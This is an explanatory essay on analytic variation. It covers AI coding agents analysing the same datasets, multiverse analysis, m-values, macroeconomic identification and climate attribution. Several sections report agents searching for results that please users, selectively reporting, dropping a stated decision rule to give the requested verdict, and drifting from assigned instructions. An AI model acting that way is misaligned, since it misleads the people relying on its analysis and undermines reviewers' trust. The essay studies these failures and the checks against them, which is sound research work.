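In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) tested whether copies of the same AI model, which have had the same training, agree more than people do. They ran 150 Claude Code agents, 100 on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6, and gave them all the same instructions and the same 2015 to 2024 trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the US stock market. The six questions were about trends, such as whether daily trading volume had changed, so the agents did not have to deal with confounding.

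The agents still disagreed. The 90 that measured volume in dollars found that it had risen by about 6% a year, and the 60 that counted shares found that it had fallen by about 5% a year. Both groups were right. For example, if a fund's price doubles while the number of shares traded falls by 30%, the dollar value of trading rises by 40%. The instructions had not specified which measure to use, and few of the agents' reports gave a reader reason to suspect that the other measure would give the opposite answer.

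The choice also depended on the model. For market efficiency, all 50 Opus agents used one family of measures and 87 of the 100 Sonnet agents used another. Running only Opus, however many times, would not have revealed that the other family was in common use.

Gao and Xiao then gave each agent written reviews from two AI reviewers and let it revise its report. Finally, they showed every agent the five reports the AI reviewers had rated highest and let it revise again. The table gives the interquartile range of the estimates at each stage, in percentage points per year.

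| Question: did this change? | First reports | After AI review | After seeing top reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread (gap between best buying and selling prices) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised spread (traders' gross profit from that gap) | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility within the day | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
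| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

AI review left the spread almost unchanged, although 42% of the agents changed the measure they reported. Each agent had received different criticisms, and about as many moved away from the middle as towards it. The top reports had a much larger effect, reducing the spread by 80 to 99% where agents converged on a measure. For price impact, the share of agents using the most popular measure rose from 56% to 99%.

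Gao and Xiao attribute the convergence to imitation, and the results for the volume question support this explanation. The top reports were split between measuring volume in dollars and in shares. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Estimates within each measure became almost identical, but the gap between the measures remained. For market efficiency and volatility, the spread of estimates grew because the top reports introduced new options that agents adopted inconsistently.

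Anyone who saw only the last round on price impact would have thought the question nearly settled. But the agents had no new data, and AI reviewers had rated the reports they copied highly without testing them against a known answer. An AI system that shows its agents earlier successful papers could produce the same false impression of agreement.

### Agents that want a particular answer

The SPY agents had no reason to prefer one result to another, but users often do, and an agent can usually tell what they hope to find. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) varied the analyst's attitude. They used three datasets: football referees' red cards to players with lighter and darker skin, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and US election surveys that record how much television news people watch. Agents built on four language models each received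 a hypothesis and an exact estimand. Some received neutral instructions, some were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and some were told to look for support for it.

Across 4,946 runs, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical agents and those most strongly instructed to find support by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming trial. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect, so most of the shift came from telling agents to search for a result. The shift was largest in the trial data, so random assignment does not by itself protect a result from a determined search. This is only one trial, however, and it doesn't contradict the finding that experiments are more robust on average.

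An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each run, including its code and intermediate results. It passed 3,303 runs (67%). It rejected 23% of the runs with neutral instructions and 57% of those with the strongest push towards support, so it was catching some of the misconduct. The gap narrowed among the runs that passed but did not disappear.

Miao and colleagues found a larger effect of belief alone. They gave each agent a short statement of belief on one side of one of four debates. The debates were about immigration and support for the welfare state, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask any agent for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, looking at the earlier results as it went, and then chose one of the 100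 as its finding. There were 20 agents on each side of each debate, which gave 160 reports.

Agents with opposing beliefs obtained almost the same results in the first round and then diverged. On immigration, the gap between the two sides' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views in an earlier study of the same data. Part of the gap came from which models the agents tried, and the rest from which one they reported. For example, two agents found much the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The one that believed immigration erodes support took this as evidence, while the other decided that differences between countries were distorting the result and adjusted for them. Such an adjustment is often good practice, but only the second agent had a reason to look for one, because the result contradicted its belief.

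Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship with welfare attitudes. The agents on the two sides still reported opposed results, with a gap about 40% as large as before. This test works like a negative control, because the agents' choices must have produced the gap that remained.

Reviewers passed most of the reports, and the pass rates for opposing beliefs did not differ significantly. A different AI model, GPT-5.4, checked for methodological errors serious enough to make an estimate untrustworthy and passed 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%. Three people with doctoral-level statistical training reviewed each report in a sample of 40, and a majority passed 31 of them, or 78%. The agents still diverged in a similar way when Miao and colleagues fixed the estimand in advance on the immigration question, so the disagreement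 did not arise merely because the two sides were estimating different quantities.

The reviewers read a structured summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a typical publication, and did not see the other 99 models. Their ratings also matched only weakly, with agreement of 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A pass from two of three such reviewers is therefore mild evidence that an analysis is sound. Peer review usually provides this kind of evidence, and here it was not enough to decide between two opposed conclusions.

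Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) also studied the immigration question in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, but reached a different result about the effect of an agent's beliefs. They ran two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each. Giving an agent an anti-immigration belief changed which methods it used but did not shift its average estimates or its verdicts.

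The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Miao and colleagues used an older AI model, made each agent look at ten rounds of results and had it report a single finding. Alizadeh and colleagues let their agents report as many statistical models as they liked, which leaves less room for a preference to affect the final choice of what to report. The evidence does not show which difference mattered. It also does not show that newer AI models are immune to a user's opinions, or that every opinion biases the analysis.

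Claude Code, one of the agents Alizadeh and colleagues tested, found the hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 runs, but in 18 of 20 when directly asked for support. The spread of its estimates stayed essentially the same, but it had stopped applying the rule that turned them into a verdict, so someone who read only the conclusions would have been badly misled. This fault is easy to catch if the analyst must state the rule in advance, such as "supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant". Anyone can then apply the rule to the numbers without being an expert on immigration.

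In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Samuel Asher and colleagues (2026) tested the same two kinds of agent in 640 sessions to see whether they would search for a more impressive result to please a user. The agents mostly kept to standard analyses under ordinary pressure, but some ways of wording the request led them to search through specifications and report inflated estimates. Miao and colleagues summarise both this study and the one by Bertran and colleagues as finding large effects from explicit prompting and only modest ones from a hint about the preferred direction. An agent's refusal to manipulate an analysis when asked outright is therefore poor evidence that it will never do so.

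### Showing the whole set of analyses

If a single analysis could easily have come out differently, an analyst can run the others too. To make a specification curve, she lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every sensible combination, and sorts the estimates from lowest to highest. Under each estimate, she marks the choices that produced it. Researchers call the full set of analyses a multiverse.

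Miao and colleagues built such a curve for the immigration question from the models their agents had tried, and added a third group of agents with no assigned belief. Of more than 6,000 analyses, 4,392 passed quality checks and AI review. The estimates ranged from negative to positive, and 71% were negative.

The most useful part of the curve is the record of the choices behind each analysis. Analyses that used the stock of immigrants, meaning how many live in a country, mostly gave negative results, while those that used the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Agents that favoured immigration were more likely to use flows. A computer model that was given only the choices behind two analyses, one with a positive result and one with a negative, could pick out the positive one 92% of the time. Readers who disagree about immigration can then debate whether the stock or the flow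 is the right measure for their question, instead of arguing about the answer. A specialist may be able to settle which measure is right without knowing which answer it leads to.

A curve can also mislead because it gives weak analyses the same weight as strong ones. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that many poorly justified alternatives can hide a meaningful effect, and that an AI-built multiverse gives a researcher more results to pick from. Running 4,392 analyses and publishing only one is worse than running only that one.

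Preregistration deals with that temptation by having the analyst deposit a dated plan with an independent registry before seeing any results, so that readers can compare the plan with the paper. It works best when the data do not exist yet. With public records, such as 40 years of bird counts, nobody can easily show that an analyst had not already looked at them. An AI agent makes this problem worse because it can run 100 analyses in an afternoon and then write a plan for the one that came out best.

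Agents also follow their analysis plans only loosely. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the number of models each plan implied with the number the analyst ran. Human teams ran 1.8 times as many models as planned, and Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many. Codex ran about as many as planned on average, but individual runs varied widely. Extra models can be useful checks, but readers need to know which ones were planned.

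An organiser can enforce the order in which AI analysts work. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) does this in a reanalysis of 324 finance papers. The agents that prepare and check each dataset may not estimate how the treatment relates to any outcome, and another agent fixes the list of alternative analyses before any agent estimates one. No agent may check its own work or read published criticisms or reanalyses of the paper in question. Nobody could impose these rules on human economists, who remember what they have already read. But the rules cannot remove what a model learned about a famous paper in training.

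Another remedy is to publish every run. Bertran and colleagues argue that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis should include the exact prompts along with the code and data. Full logs would have revealed the 99 unreported models behind each of Miao and colleagues' reports, and the logs of Claude Code's runs would show where it dropped its decision rule. But a user could run an agent 60 times and submit only the log of the best session, which would be a complete and accurate record of that session but would not show the other 59.

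These runs are cheap enough to help a sceptical reader as much as a dishonest author. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so a journal could run 60 of its own for roughly $100 without relying on the author's honesty. Bertran and colleagues tried a version of this by giving agents the published method of one human team that had studied the referees and letting them fill in the details the team had left out. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so those details did not matter much. If the estimates had varied widely, a reader would have known to ask what the team had chosen for those details and why.

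Written descriptions of methods often omit more than their authors realise. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce a published paper on immigration, the agents matched its numbers perfectly if they had the original code. With only the description of the methods, they almost never matched the numbers exactly, though they usually recovered the direction and statistical significance of the results. Four decisions about how to prepare the data appeared only in the code. One was how to handle a household income of 999,996, which the survey recorded when someone had not answered.

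### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number that states how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. They call it the m-value, short for multiverse value:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it)

The m-value measures how often a different sound analysis of the same data would produce a result as extreme as the one reported. A p-value instead accounts for chance in the data, assuming a single fixed analysis. If analysts picked at random from the full set of sound analyses, 5% of results would have an m-value below 0.05.

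Suppose a paper reports that a new road reduced the number of owls nearby, with z = −2.8. That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005, which looks like strong evidence. A journal has agents produce 200 other analyses of the same counts, all of which pass review. Four of them give a z of −2.8 or lower, and 196 give a higher one. Then

m = 2 × 4/200 = 0.04

If the analysis is right, the result is unlikely to be a fluke of sampling, but few other analysts would have obtained it. The journal's editors would want to know what the four analyses have in common. If the paper had reported z = −1.0 and 90 of the 200 analyses had given that value or lower, m would be 0.90. The result would then be typical, but its p-value of about 0.32 would provide little evidence of an effect.

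Miao and colleagues applied this to 897 analyses of the immigration data by 42 human teams, comparing them with 4,392 analyses by their own agents. The central 95% of the agents' results ran from z = −5.3 to z = 2.9, so the same data could support a strong negative effect or a clearly positive one. Measured as effect sizes, that range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. The m-value was below 0.05 for 13.5% of all the human analyses and 40% of the statistically significant ones, compared with 16.7% of the agents' statistically significant analyses.

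Miao and colleagues take the excess as a sign of substantial selective reporting by people. It may well be, but people may also have used methods that the agents did not try. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent used. An expert who has a good reason to use an unusual method will get a low m-value whether or not she looked at the result first. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the comparison set with GPT-5.4 agents, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of 0.05. The quirks of one language model therefore probably don't explain the excess, but both models could leave out the same methods.

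### When every analysis shares a bias

The analyses in each of these distributions could all be wrong in the same way. Suppose nobody recorded how much woodland the builders cleared before the road opened, and the omission lowers every estimate, including the published one, by the same amount. The published result then keeps its place in the ranking, so by definition m is still 0.04. No specification curve built from those counts would reveal the problem either. In the first worked example, where nobody had recorded lifestyle, every analysis would have made the useless treatment appear to save lives.

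The correct analysis may even be the unusual one. Hernán and colleagues' corrected analysis of hormone therapy would have had a low m-value if compared with a set of analyses that all started follow-up too late. A low m-value is a reason to ask the author why she chose her method, and she may have a good answer.

The set also depends on who decides which analyses are reasonable, so m can change even when the data do not. In the owl example, suppose specialists reject 100 of the 200 analyses because their counting method misses most owls, but keep the four with low results. Then m doubles to 0.08. If the road's builders instead add 200 weak analyses that find nothing, m falls to 0.02 and the owl paper looks more extreme. Its author could respond by adding analyses that resemble her own.

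Choosing a set of analyses still requires judgement when an AI system draws it up. *Agentic Path Maps* notes that there is no correct multiverse and that people still have to interpret the results. A fixed list of choices can also leave out important ones. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 analytic decisions that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work fell outside the list they had prepared, and in one case such a decision changed the conclusion. Bertran and colleagues say that any definition of a reasonable analysis depends on the standards someone chooses, and that there are too many analyses for people to review them all.

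One of the better ways to choose analyses is to have people who expect opposite answers each nominate some before anyone sees a result, and let each object to the other's in writing. The organiser then calculates the m-value for each list and for the analyses both sides accept. If the owl result has a low m-value only on the builders' list, readers know that the dispute is about that list. The organiser does not need to know more about owls than either side does, though someone still has to judge the objections.

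Negative controls can narrow the set of analyses without relying on anyone's opinion of the methods. The journal could run all 200 analyses on owl counts from before anyone started work on the road, when its effect must have been zero, and drop any that tend to find an effect. This would catch a bias even if many of the analyses shared it, provided the bias was already present in those earlier years. It would miss the cleared woodland, because the builders cleared it just before the road opened. Someone would have to learn about the clearing from old photographs of the site or from a person who was there.

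## Natural experiments and policy changes in macroeconomics

Like the owl study, most studies of macroeconomic policy have to deal with two changes at once. For example, a study might ask how a rise in the interest rate affects prices and output, the total amount an economy produces. Central banks usually raise rates because the economy is growing fast or inflation is high. Nakamura and Steinsson (2018), in *Identification in Macroeconomics*, note that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, employs hundreds of economists to study every bit of data about the economy before it sets rates. The better these economists do their job, the harder it is to separate the effect of a rate rise from the effect of the conditions that prompted it.

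### Three models that fit the same data

An analyst can start by predicting this quarter's output and interest rate from past data, and then look at the surprises, the parts she failed to predict. Suppose these have only two sources. One is a change in demand, such as a burst of consumer spending, to which the central bank may react. The other is a policy shock, a change in the rate that is not a reaction to the economy. Then

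output surprise = a × demand change + b × policy shock

rate surprise = c × demand change + d × policy shock

She wants to know b/d, the change in output for each point that a policy shock adds to the rate. If the two sources are independent and each has a variance of 1, the data give her three numbers:

variance of output = a² + b²

variance of the rate = c² + d²

covariance = ac + bd

There are four unknown responses, so three numbers cannot determine them. Suppose the variances are 1 and 5 and the covariance is 1. All of these models fit perfectly:

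| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand change: effect on output (a) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Policy shock: effect on output (b) | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Demand change: effect on the rate (c) | 1 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Policy shock: effect on the rate (d) | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Effect on output of a one-point rate rise (b/d) | 0 | −0.6 | about +0.3 |

More data would not add a fourth number, so the analyst needs an assumption from outside the data. If she assumes that output cannot respond to the interest rate within the quarter, then b = 0 and she gets Model A. If she assumes only that a policy shock cannot raise output, she rules out Model C but keeps A, B and many others.

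In *Macroeconomics and Reality*, Sims (1980) argued that the large models of his day relied on assumptions of this kind that nobody had good reason to believe. One model treated over 90 variables as determined outside the economy, including an interest rate that the Fed itself set. Even assumptions that look safe can fail. Weather in Brazil does not affect Americans' taste for coffee, but Americans who read about a frost there may stock up before the price rises. Sims also observed that models with rather different accounts of behaviour often fit the data about equally well.

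He proposed a simpler method, the vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from past values of all of them. It needs fewer assumptions to make forecasts, but an analyst who wants to estimate a causal effect must still add an assumption, often that b = 0. *Shock Identification with GPT*, by Betz, Dix and Streit, reports that about 48% of the literature on monetary policy takes this approach or a close variant.

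The timing assumption also doesn't account for information the central bank had but the analyst's model lacks. On 17 September 2001 the Fed cut its target rate from 3.5% to 3% because of the terrorist attacks six days earlier. None of the variables in a typical model had changed yet, so an analyst using such a model would treat the cut as a policy shock. If output then turned out weaker than the model predicted, she would blame the rate cut for damage the attacks had done.

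### Rate changes that the economy did not prompt

Researchers can look for natural experiments instead of modelling all the Fed's reasons for changing policy. A natural experiment here is a policy change made for reasons unrelated to where output was heading.

Christina and David Romer looked for natural experiments in the Fed's records. In 1989 they identified six occasions after the Second World War when the Fed set out to slow the economy to reduce inflation, and they later added a seventh. Unemployment rose sharply after each one. Their paper *Does Monetary Policy Matter?* extended the method to minutes and transcripts from 1946 to 2016, looking for large changes in monetary policy that did not respond to current or expected economic activity. The method assumes that nothing else that affects output tended to happen at the same times. With seven episodes, this assumption could easily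 fail by chance, and critics pointed out that several of the dates fell close to oil shocks. Other researchers may also struggle to reproduce the Romers' reading of the documents.

In 2004 the Romers took another approach and adjusted rate changes for the Fed's internal forecasts. Those forecasts should already include whatever the Fed knew about the coming year, so any remaining rate changes would come from other sources, such as political pressure or a new chairman's stronger dislike of inflation.

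A third approach uses financial markets. Traders bet on the Fed's decision before each of its eight scheduled meetings a year, so the change in market interest rates in the 30 minutes around the announcement measures how much the decision surprised them. Researchers assume that traders had already taken account of all public information and that nothing else important happened in those 30 minutes. These assumptions are fairly safe for estimating the announcement's effect on market rates. Its effect on output is harder to estimate, because the surprises are small and many other things affect output over the next two years. An announcement can also reveal what the Fed thinks of the economy. Nakamura and Steinsson found that professional forecasters raised their growth forecasts after a surprise tightening, the opposite of what standard theory implies. The forecasters may have taken the decision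 as a sign that the Fed had good news about the economy.

Researchers can also compare regions, which gives them many more observations. Suppose a rate rise lowers output by 1% in a state where most households have large mortgages and by 0.4% in a state where few do. Comparing the states gives a difference of 0.6 percentage points, which leaves out the 0.4% fall they share, including any effect through exports or the national mood. Most of Project APE's papers compare places or groups in this way, so they miss economy-wide effects too.

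Comparing regions misses effects shared by all of them, which can be large or even run in the opposite direction. Nakamura and Steinsson compared states with more and less military industry, such as California and Illinois, when the national defence budget rose. Each extra dollar of spending in one state relative to another raised its relative output by about $1.50. Most credible estimates for the whole country are lower, between $0.50 and $1.00, partly because the Fed may raise rates and the government must eventually raise taxes, which affects every state. The regional figure is still useful because the textbook version of one major theory implies that it should be below $1. The comparison is therefore evidence against that theory, even though it does not directly measure the national effect.

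### What 409 studies found

Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues collected 4,871 estimates from 409 studies of how output, prices and interest rates respond over time to monetary policy (*The overstated effects of conventional monetary policy on output and prices*, 2025). The table gives the effect of a one-point rise in the interest rate.

| | Simple average of published estimates | Average after correcting for publication bias | Unlikely to exceed |
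|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in output | about 1% | about 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Largest fall in prices | 0.75% | about 0.15% | 0.25% |

Publication bias arises here because researchers tend to report the results they expect. In *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation than conventional wisdom suggests*, a summary of the study, Enzinger and colleagues estimate that a clear fall in output two years after a rate rise was about 35 times as likely to be published as a clear increase. As a check, they looked for the same bias in the studies' estimates of the interest rate's own path, which few researchers have a reason to distort, and found no meaningful sign of it.

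They also warn that an AI system asked to summarise this literature will probably repeat the uncorrected averages. They did not test this, but the worry is reasonable, since the published studies a model learns from are a biased selection.

Correcting for selection does not correct the identifying assumptions. After correction, studies based on market surprises still gave a peak fall in output of about 1%, four times the average for all methods. The choice of method can also change the explanation for a recession. Coibion (2012) found that, under the Romers' 2004 approach, monetary policy shocks account for most of the swings in industrial production, unemployment and inflation. The approach also implies that policy caused the 1990 recession, which most economists explain differently.

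### The Lucas critique

Most interest rate changes are ordinary responses to the economy. Aruoba and Drechsel's *Identifying Monetary Policy Shocks* classified the Fed's large increases of 2022 as almost entirely systematic. Researchers who want to estimate the effects of such increases have to generalise from unusual ones, but people may react differently to a rate rise that follows a familiar pattern.

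In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas turned this concern into a general argument. People decide what to buy, whom to hire and how much to borrow based partly on what they expect policymakers to do, and those expectations depend on how policymakers usually behave. A relationship fitted to past data therefore reflects both people's underlying behaviour and their expectations under the old policy. If policymakers adopt a new policy and people notice, their expectations change, and the fitted relationship may no longer hold.

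Suppose that output falls by 0.25% for each year that people expect a one-point rate rise to last. Under the old policy every rise lasted two years, so an analyst correctly finds that a rise lowers output by 0.5%. The central bank then announces that it will reverse every rise after six months. Once people believe the announcement, a rise lowers output by only 0.125%, and the analyst's estimate is four times too large. She could not have discovered this from any amount of the old data, because the length of the rises never varied.

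Sims accepted the argument but thought it applied to fewer decisions than it seemed to. Choosing a new policy rule requires a model of how expectations would change. But central bankers usually want to know what will happen if they set this quarter's rate a little higher, within a policy that people already understand. A model fitted to the past can predict that accurately. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people would see a particular change as part of the existing policy, which the fitted model cannot show.

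One remedy is to model expectations explicitly, but this requires assumptions about how people form them, and the data may not determine those assumptions either. According to Bobasu, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2025), central banks in the euro area hedge by using both models built strictly from theories of how people plan ahead and looser models chosen largely because they fit the data.

### What good forecasts can rule out

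A model can forecast well and still be wrong about what a policy would do. In all three models in the table above, the best forecast of output rises by 0.2 (the covariance of 1 divided by the variance of 5) for each point the interest rate is above its expected level, because a high rate is usually a sign of strong demand. But in Model B, if the central bank raised the rate by a point for reasons unrelated to demand, output would fall by 0.6. Even an excellent forecasting record would not help anyone choose between the models, since all three give the same forecast.

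A false assumption can even improve forecasts. Sims explained that restricting a model with many variables reduces the noise in its estimates, which can outweigh the harm from restrictions that are not quite true. Leamer (1985) assumed that vector autoregressions could forecast well, but objected to the causal conclusions their users drew from them.

Forecasts can still rule out some claims. A pattern that disappears in new data probably arose by chance or from searching through too many models. If a complete model implies that output and interest rates should move in opposite directions, but they keep rising together, some part of the model is wrong, although the failure does not show which part. If a model's forecasts get worse soon after a policy change, its users have reason to suspect that the forecasts relied on a relationship the old policy had created.

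### An AI agent with a locked scorer and a complete log

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested whether an AI agent can search for better forecasts without hiding how it found them. The agent works with four files: written instructions, a program that scores each attempt, the forecasting method, and a log of every attempt and its score. The agent edits the forecasting method but may not change the scoring program. It keeps an edit if the score improves and otherwise goes back to the previous version.

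The task was to combine 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one. A simple average of forecasts is notoriously hard to beat. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, ran three separate searches with 661 logged attempts in total, using data up to 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, then scored the final methods on them. The table shows each method's root mean squared error (the typical size of its errors) divided by that of the simple average, so a number below 1 is an improvement.

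| | Data used in the search | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Run 2 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Run 3 | 0.81 | 1.09 | 1.17 |

Run 3 did worse than the simple average on new data, although a reader who saw only the first column would have expected it to do better than Run 1. The later data therefore showed that its apparent improvement was false. They provide weaker evidence that the other two runs found real improvements, because with only 36 quarters neither result was statistically significant (the p-value for Run 2 was 0.127). Shin also cautions that the language model's training data may have included information about the later period.

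Another problem was that all three runs drifted away from their assigned method as improvements became harder to find. The instructions told the agent to tune only that method and not to combine it with others, but they also encouraged radical ideas if progress stalled. A human reviewer can see from the log when a run drifted, and can reject a result that answers a different question from the one she asked.

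This is a good check on a forecasting claim, but it does not test a causal one. Most of Run 2's advantage came from a step that corrected each forecast by 80% of the latest error. Without that step, its error ratio on the later data was 0.99. The correction works if errors tend to persist, whatever causes them, so we can learn little from its success about how the euro area economy works.

Shin suggests that researchers could use the same loop for causal versions of vector autoregressions. They would need to choose the scorer carefully, because one that measured forecast errors would give Models A, B and C the same score. If the scorer instead rewarded results that look sensible, the agent would keep searching until it found a model in which a rate rise lowered output. It would quickly reproduce the bias that Enzinger and colleagues found in decades of published work.

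### AI systems that read central bank records

Language models are better suited to the slow work of searching documents for natural experiments. *Identifying Monetary Policy Shocks in Newspapers using GPT* (Betz, Bofinger and colleagues, 2026) used them to classify European Central Bank decisions as expected, unexpectedly restrictive or unexpectedly expansionary, based on 7,620 articles from eleven European newspapers. The results closely matched measures based on market prices, except during financial turmoil.

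Other projects use the Fed's own documents. A later version of Aruoba and Drechsel's *Identifying Monetary Policy Shocks* finds that the text of staff reports contains important information missing from the numerical forecasts in the same reports. The Romers' 2004 method leaves out that information because it adjusts only for the numbers. In *Monetary Policy Shocks*, Fernández-Fuertes (2025) had several AI agents read Fed publications before each meeting and predict the Fed's decision. The difference between the predicted and actual decisions was meant to measure the surprise. His poster on the work covers 269 meetings from 1996 to 2025.

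These methods reduce two weaknesses of the original narrative approach. Anyone with the same documents, model and prompts can repeat the classification, at least approximately, and an AI system can read far more meetings than a pair of economists can. The methods still need an identifying assumption. If a central bank surprised everyone because it had noticed a recession coming, even a perfect reading of the newspapers would count the decision as a surprise, and the analysis could attribute to that decision a recession that was already on its way.

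It is also hard to tell whether the new measures are better than the old ones. Their agreement with market surprises is some reassurance, but both could have the same fault. Aruoba and Drechsel report that their shocks produce effects consistent with the theoretical consensus, and Fernández-Fuertes makes a similar point about his. If researchers accept a measure because it shows that higher rates reduce prices, they cannot use it as independent evidence of that effect. In a fairer test, specialists would classify a random sample of decisions from the documents alone, without seeing what happened to the economy afterwards. The AI system is harder to blind, since its training data may include what followed.

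### Predictions registered before the decision

Before a central bank meets, an AI analyst could register two forecasts for output and prices, one for a half-point rate increase and one for no change. A single decision cannot test the predicted difference between them. Over many decisions, however, an evaluator could check whether output after surprise increases fell short of the no-change forecasts by the predicted amount.

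This would be slow. Suppose other events move output over two years with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and the organiser wants to know whether a one-point rise lowers output by 1% or by 0.25%. If every decision came with a quarter-point surprise, the two predictions would differ by about 0.19 points each time. The standard error after n decisions is 2/√n, and reducing it to half that difference would take about 455 decisions, or 57 years at eight meetings a year. With full-point surprises, 28 decisions would be enough, but a central bank that produced that many would probably have changed how people form their expectations.

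Large policy changes are more informative, but other things tend to happen at the same time. In 1936 and 1937 the Fed doubled the reserves banks had to hold, and industrial production then fell by a third within a year. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz considered this close to a crucial experiment. But the government had also just ended a large bonus for veterans and begun to collect Social Security taxes, and there was widespread labour unrest. Someone who had registered a prediction that the Fed's decision would cause a recession would have been right about the recession but possibly wrong about its cause.

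Registered predictions would work better if they covered the intermediate steps. Nakamura and Steinsson divide the question into how much policy affects real interest rates, exchange rates and other relative prices, and how much those prices affect output. Much of the first part can be seen in market prices within minutes. When the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in 1973, month-to-month swings in the inflation-adjusted exchange rate between the US and Germany became more than four times as large almost at once, and it is hard to think of another cause. If an analyst repeatedly gets these early steps wrong, readers have reason to doubt its account of the later ones without waiting two years for the results.

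Policy reversals help with the second part, because a rival cause would have to reverse at the same times. The Fed raised rates sharply from October 1979, cut them in the spring and summer of 1980, then raised them again and held them high until 1982. Output fell, recovered and fell again more or less in step. This is much better evidence than a single fall, though the government also imposed credit controls in March 1980 and lifted them in July. As with the sealed trial estimates, the analyst should list in advance the other events that would change its prediction, and say by how much.

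## Climate attribution by simulated counterfactuals

Climate scientists have no second Earth to experiment on, but they can simulate one from physical laws that others have tested in laboratories. After a deadly heatwave, they run a climate model once with today's greenhouse gases and once without human emissions, and compare how often such a heatwave occurs. By contrast, economists who ask what would have happened under a different interest rate have to choose between models that fit the data equally well.

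*Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* compares the problem to smoking and lung cancer. Climate change affects the probability of extreme weather, so whether it "caused" a heatwave depends on what the word means. In 2003 the climate scientist Myles Allen proposed asking how far it had changed the probability of such an event. Let p1 be the chance of the event in any one year of today's climate, and p0 the chance in a climate without human emissions. Then

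probability ratio = p1 / p0

fraction of attributable risk = 1 − p0 / p1

Suppose a heatwave now has a 1 in 50 chance of occurring in any year and would have had a 1 in 500 chance without emissions. The probability ratio is 0.02 / 0.002 = 10, and the fraction of attributable risk is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Of every ten such heatwaves in today's climate, nine are more than would be expected without emissions. The same arithmetic applies to lung cancer in smokers.

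### The European summer of 2003

*Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003* (Stott, Stone and Allen, 2004) was one of the first studies of this kind. It defined the event as a summer at least 1.6°C warmer than the 1961–1990 average across much of Europe and the Mediterranean. In records going back to 1851, only 2003 was that warm. The study used the climate model HadCM3 to estimate how often such summers would occur with and without human influence.

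The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives Stott and his colleagues' best estimate of the attributable fraction as 0.75, which corresponds to a fourfold increase in risk. Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives the range as twofold to tenfold. Stott and his colleagues based their main claim on the lower end, stating with more than 90% confidence that human influence had at least doubled the risk.

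The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, noted that the study assumed summers had become warmer without becoming more variable. Greater variability would also produce more extreme summers, and there was some evidence that variability had increased slightly. The study also covered only averages over a whole summer and a large region, so it did not estimate the risk of a shorter, more local heatwave.

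### How a rapid study works

World Weather Attribution, an international group of scientists founded in 2015, now carries out such studies within weeks of an event. *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) describes the group's procedure.

The group chooses events by the harm they did, regardless of the answer it expects. The studies are still not fully representative, because events that climate change has made rarer come up for study less often. The researchers then define the event by a variable, a place, a duration and a threshold, such as the highest three-day rainfall at weather stations along the US Gulf Coast.

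Next they look for a trend in observations, ideally covering 150 years. They fit a curve to the extremes and let it move with global temperature. For heat, the centre of the curve is

μ = μ0 + αT

where T is the change in global temperature and α is how much the local extremes warm for each degree of global warming. They usually leave out the event that prompted the study, since they would not be doing the analysis without it and including it would exaggerate the trend.

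At De Bilt in the Netherlands, the hottest day of 2018 broke the record for daily average temperature by 1.6°C. The fitted curve gave an α between 2 and 4, and implied that such a day now occurs very roughly once in 300 years. The curve gave such a day zero probability in the climate of 1900, which makes the probability ratio infinite. Philip and colleagues prefer to call the event extremely unlikely around 1900, because the infinite ratio depends on assumptions about the shape of the curve.

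A trend in observations can have causes other than emissions, so the group also uses climate models. A model must be detailed enough to represent the event, and its extremes must vary about as much as the observed ones. The group also checks, as far as it can, that the model produces extremes for the right physical reasons. If fewer than two models pass, the group doesn't regard any attribution as robust.

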